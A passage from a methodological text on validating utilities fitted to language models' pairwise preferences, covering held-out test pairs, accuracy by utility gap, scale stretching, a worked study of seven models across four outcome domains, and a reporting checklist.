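and researchers choose the b that best matches the responses. A value near 1 means that the scale has the right width for predicting random pairs, while 0.5 means that it is twice too wide. On the 20-unit list, 450 random pairs with 20 responses each would estimate b with a standard error of about 0.03. In the earlier example where 5 per cent of responses were coin tosses, a fit to close pairs would give a b of about 0.55, even though its utilities correlate almost perfectly with those from random pairs.

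A b below 1 can mean that luck in the early comparisons stretched the scale or that the choice model is wrong. Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap can distinguish these explanations. If its simulated studies stretch the scale by the same factor, early luck is enough to explain the low b.

### Why held-out pairs come first

The random test pairs must stay out of the fit, and researchers should draw them before selection begins. If they instead hold out some of the pairs that the rule chose, most of the test pairs will be close in utility, and the responses to them will have influenced which other pairs went into the fit. If they test on pairs that the rule never chose, the test will be too easy, because the rule has already taken many of the close pairs.

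The next table shows the effect on the 20-unit list. It gives the share of individual responses that the utilities predict correctly under a precise fit, where the gaps have a standard error of 0.14, and under a rough fit, where they have a standard error of 1.

| Test pairs | Precise fit | Rough fit |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 unit apart | 62% | 56% |
| Less than 2 units apart, as an active rule might choose | 71% | 66% |
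| Random from the whole list | 93% | 92% |
| Left over after a rule takes 9,000 pairs less than 2 units apart | 95% | 94% |
| More than 5 units apart | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The accuracy of the same precise utilities ranges from 62 to 99.9 per cent, depending only on the test pairs. Random pairs measure accuracy across the whole list, but the result is almost the same for a precise fit as for one with errors seven times as large. Reporting accuracy separately for close, middling and distant pairs solves this. Stretching the scale doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on which outcome the fit ranks higher, so b is worth reporting too.

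Researchers should test on a fixed number of pairs rather than a percentage of all pairs. Five per cent of all pairs among 500 outcomes is 6,238, more than two-thirds as many as Mazeika and colleagues used for fitting. With a thousand test pairs, researchers could measure an accuracy of 93 per cent to within about 1.6 percentage points. After the test, they can add these pairs to the data for a final fit, where the pairs also serve as long links.

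### A worked case

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026) fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains: 168 outcomes about religions, 156 about animals, 150 about countries and 136 about political policies. Outcomes in the first three domains state how many members of a group are saved, for example 60 giant pandas. In each domain, the researchers held out a fixed random 5 per cent of pairs (459 to 701 pairs) and used active selection to choose pairs from the rest. Each fit used 3,542 to 13,572 presentations.

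Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 over the 28 fits, well above the required 0.85. It ranged from 0.889 for two models on policies to 1.000 for MiMo V2.5 Pro on religions. With 459 test pairs, an accuracy of 0.889 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so even the weakest fits probably have a true accuracy above 0.85.

The domain averages were 0.986 for religions, 0.937 for animals, 0.934 for countries and 0.921 for policies. These differences may reflect the outcomes more than the quality of the fits. Suppose, for illustration, that the 168 religion outcomes combined six religions with 28 numbers of lives, and that a model always saved the larger number. Only 3 per cent of pairs would have equal numbers. A fit based only on the number of lives would be right on all the other pairs and on about half of these, for a score of 98.5 per cent.

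The researchers also tested whether saving more members of the same group had a higher fitted utility. The rank correlation between number and utility averaged 0.9998 over the 21 fits whose outcomes included numbers, with a minimum of 0.9979. This check is useful because the right order is known in advance, and it would reveal mislabelled or badly undersampled outcomes. It is harder to pass when the numbers are close together. For DeepSeek V3.2, the utilities were 2.49 for saving 1,000 Christians and −2.57 for saving one. If utility rises with the logarithm of the number, the utilities of saving 500 and 1,000 are 0.5 apart, but those of saving 900 and 1,000 are only 0.08 apart.

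Neither test provides much evidence about how the models rank different groups when the number of people saved is equal. GLM-5.1's three highest religion outcomes were saving 1,000 Jewish people (utility 2.07), 1,000 Muslim people (2.06) and 1,000 Buddhist people (2.06). The median fit had about 120 responses per outcome, far too few to establish an order from a difference of 0.01. Small errors matter even more for the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculate. On DeepSeek's scale, an error of 0.2 in the utility gap between two groups would change the exchange rate by about 30 per cent.

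The study's appendix on elicitation reports no reruns with new pairs and no standard errors. Its main experiment needed much less precision, because it compared outcomes from the top third of each ranking with those from the bottom third. The compared outcomes differed in utility by 2.18 on average, although the smallest difference was 0.31. Sampling error in the utilities is therefore unlikely to explain the main finding, that offering models outcomes they preferred did not improve their writing.

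### What to report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table with one row per pair, giving the number of responses for each outcome in each order, the round in which the pair was chosen and whether chance or the rule chose it. For 500 outcomes this is about 9,000 rows, and other researchers could use it to repeat most of the checks above. The paper itself should state:

- the number of outcomes, distinct pairs and responses per pair, and the temperature
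- the lowest, median and highest degree, and the degrees of the top and bottom ten outcomes
- whether the graph is connected, and whether the responses give a finite fit without a penalty
- the penalty or prior, the origin and the unit of the scale
- the selection rule's settings, the seeds and the share of pairs chosen at random
- the median and largest standard error of a utility gap, and how the researchers calculated them
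- when and how they drew the held-out pairs, how many there were and how they scored ties
- held-out accuracy by size of gap, and the value of b
- the correlation and slope between runs on different pairs, with the overlap in the top and bottom ten

Lists of a model's favourite and least favourite outcomes need particular care, because chance is most likely to have exaggerated the highest and lowest utilities. Gilg and colleagues drew their lists of extreme tasks only from the half of the tasks with the smaller estimated uncertainty. Printing a standard error beside each listed outcome would let readers judge how reliable the order is.
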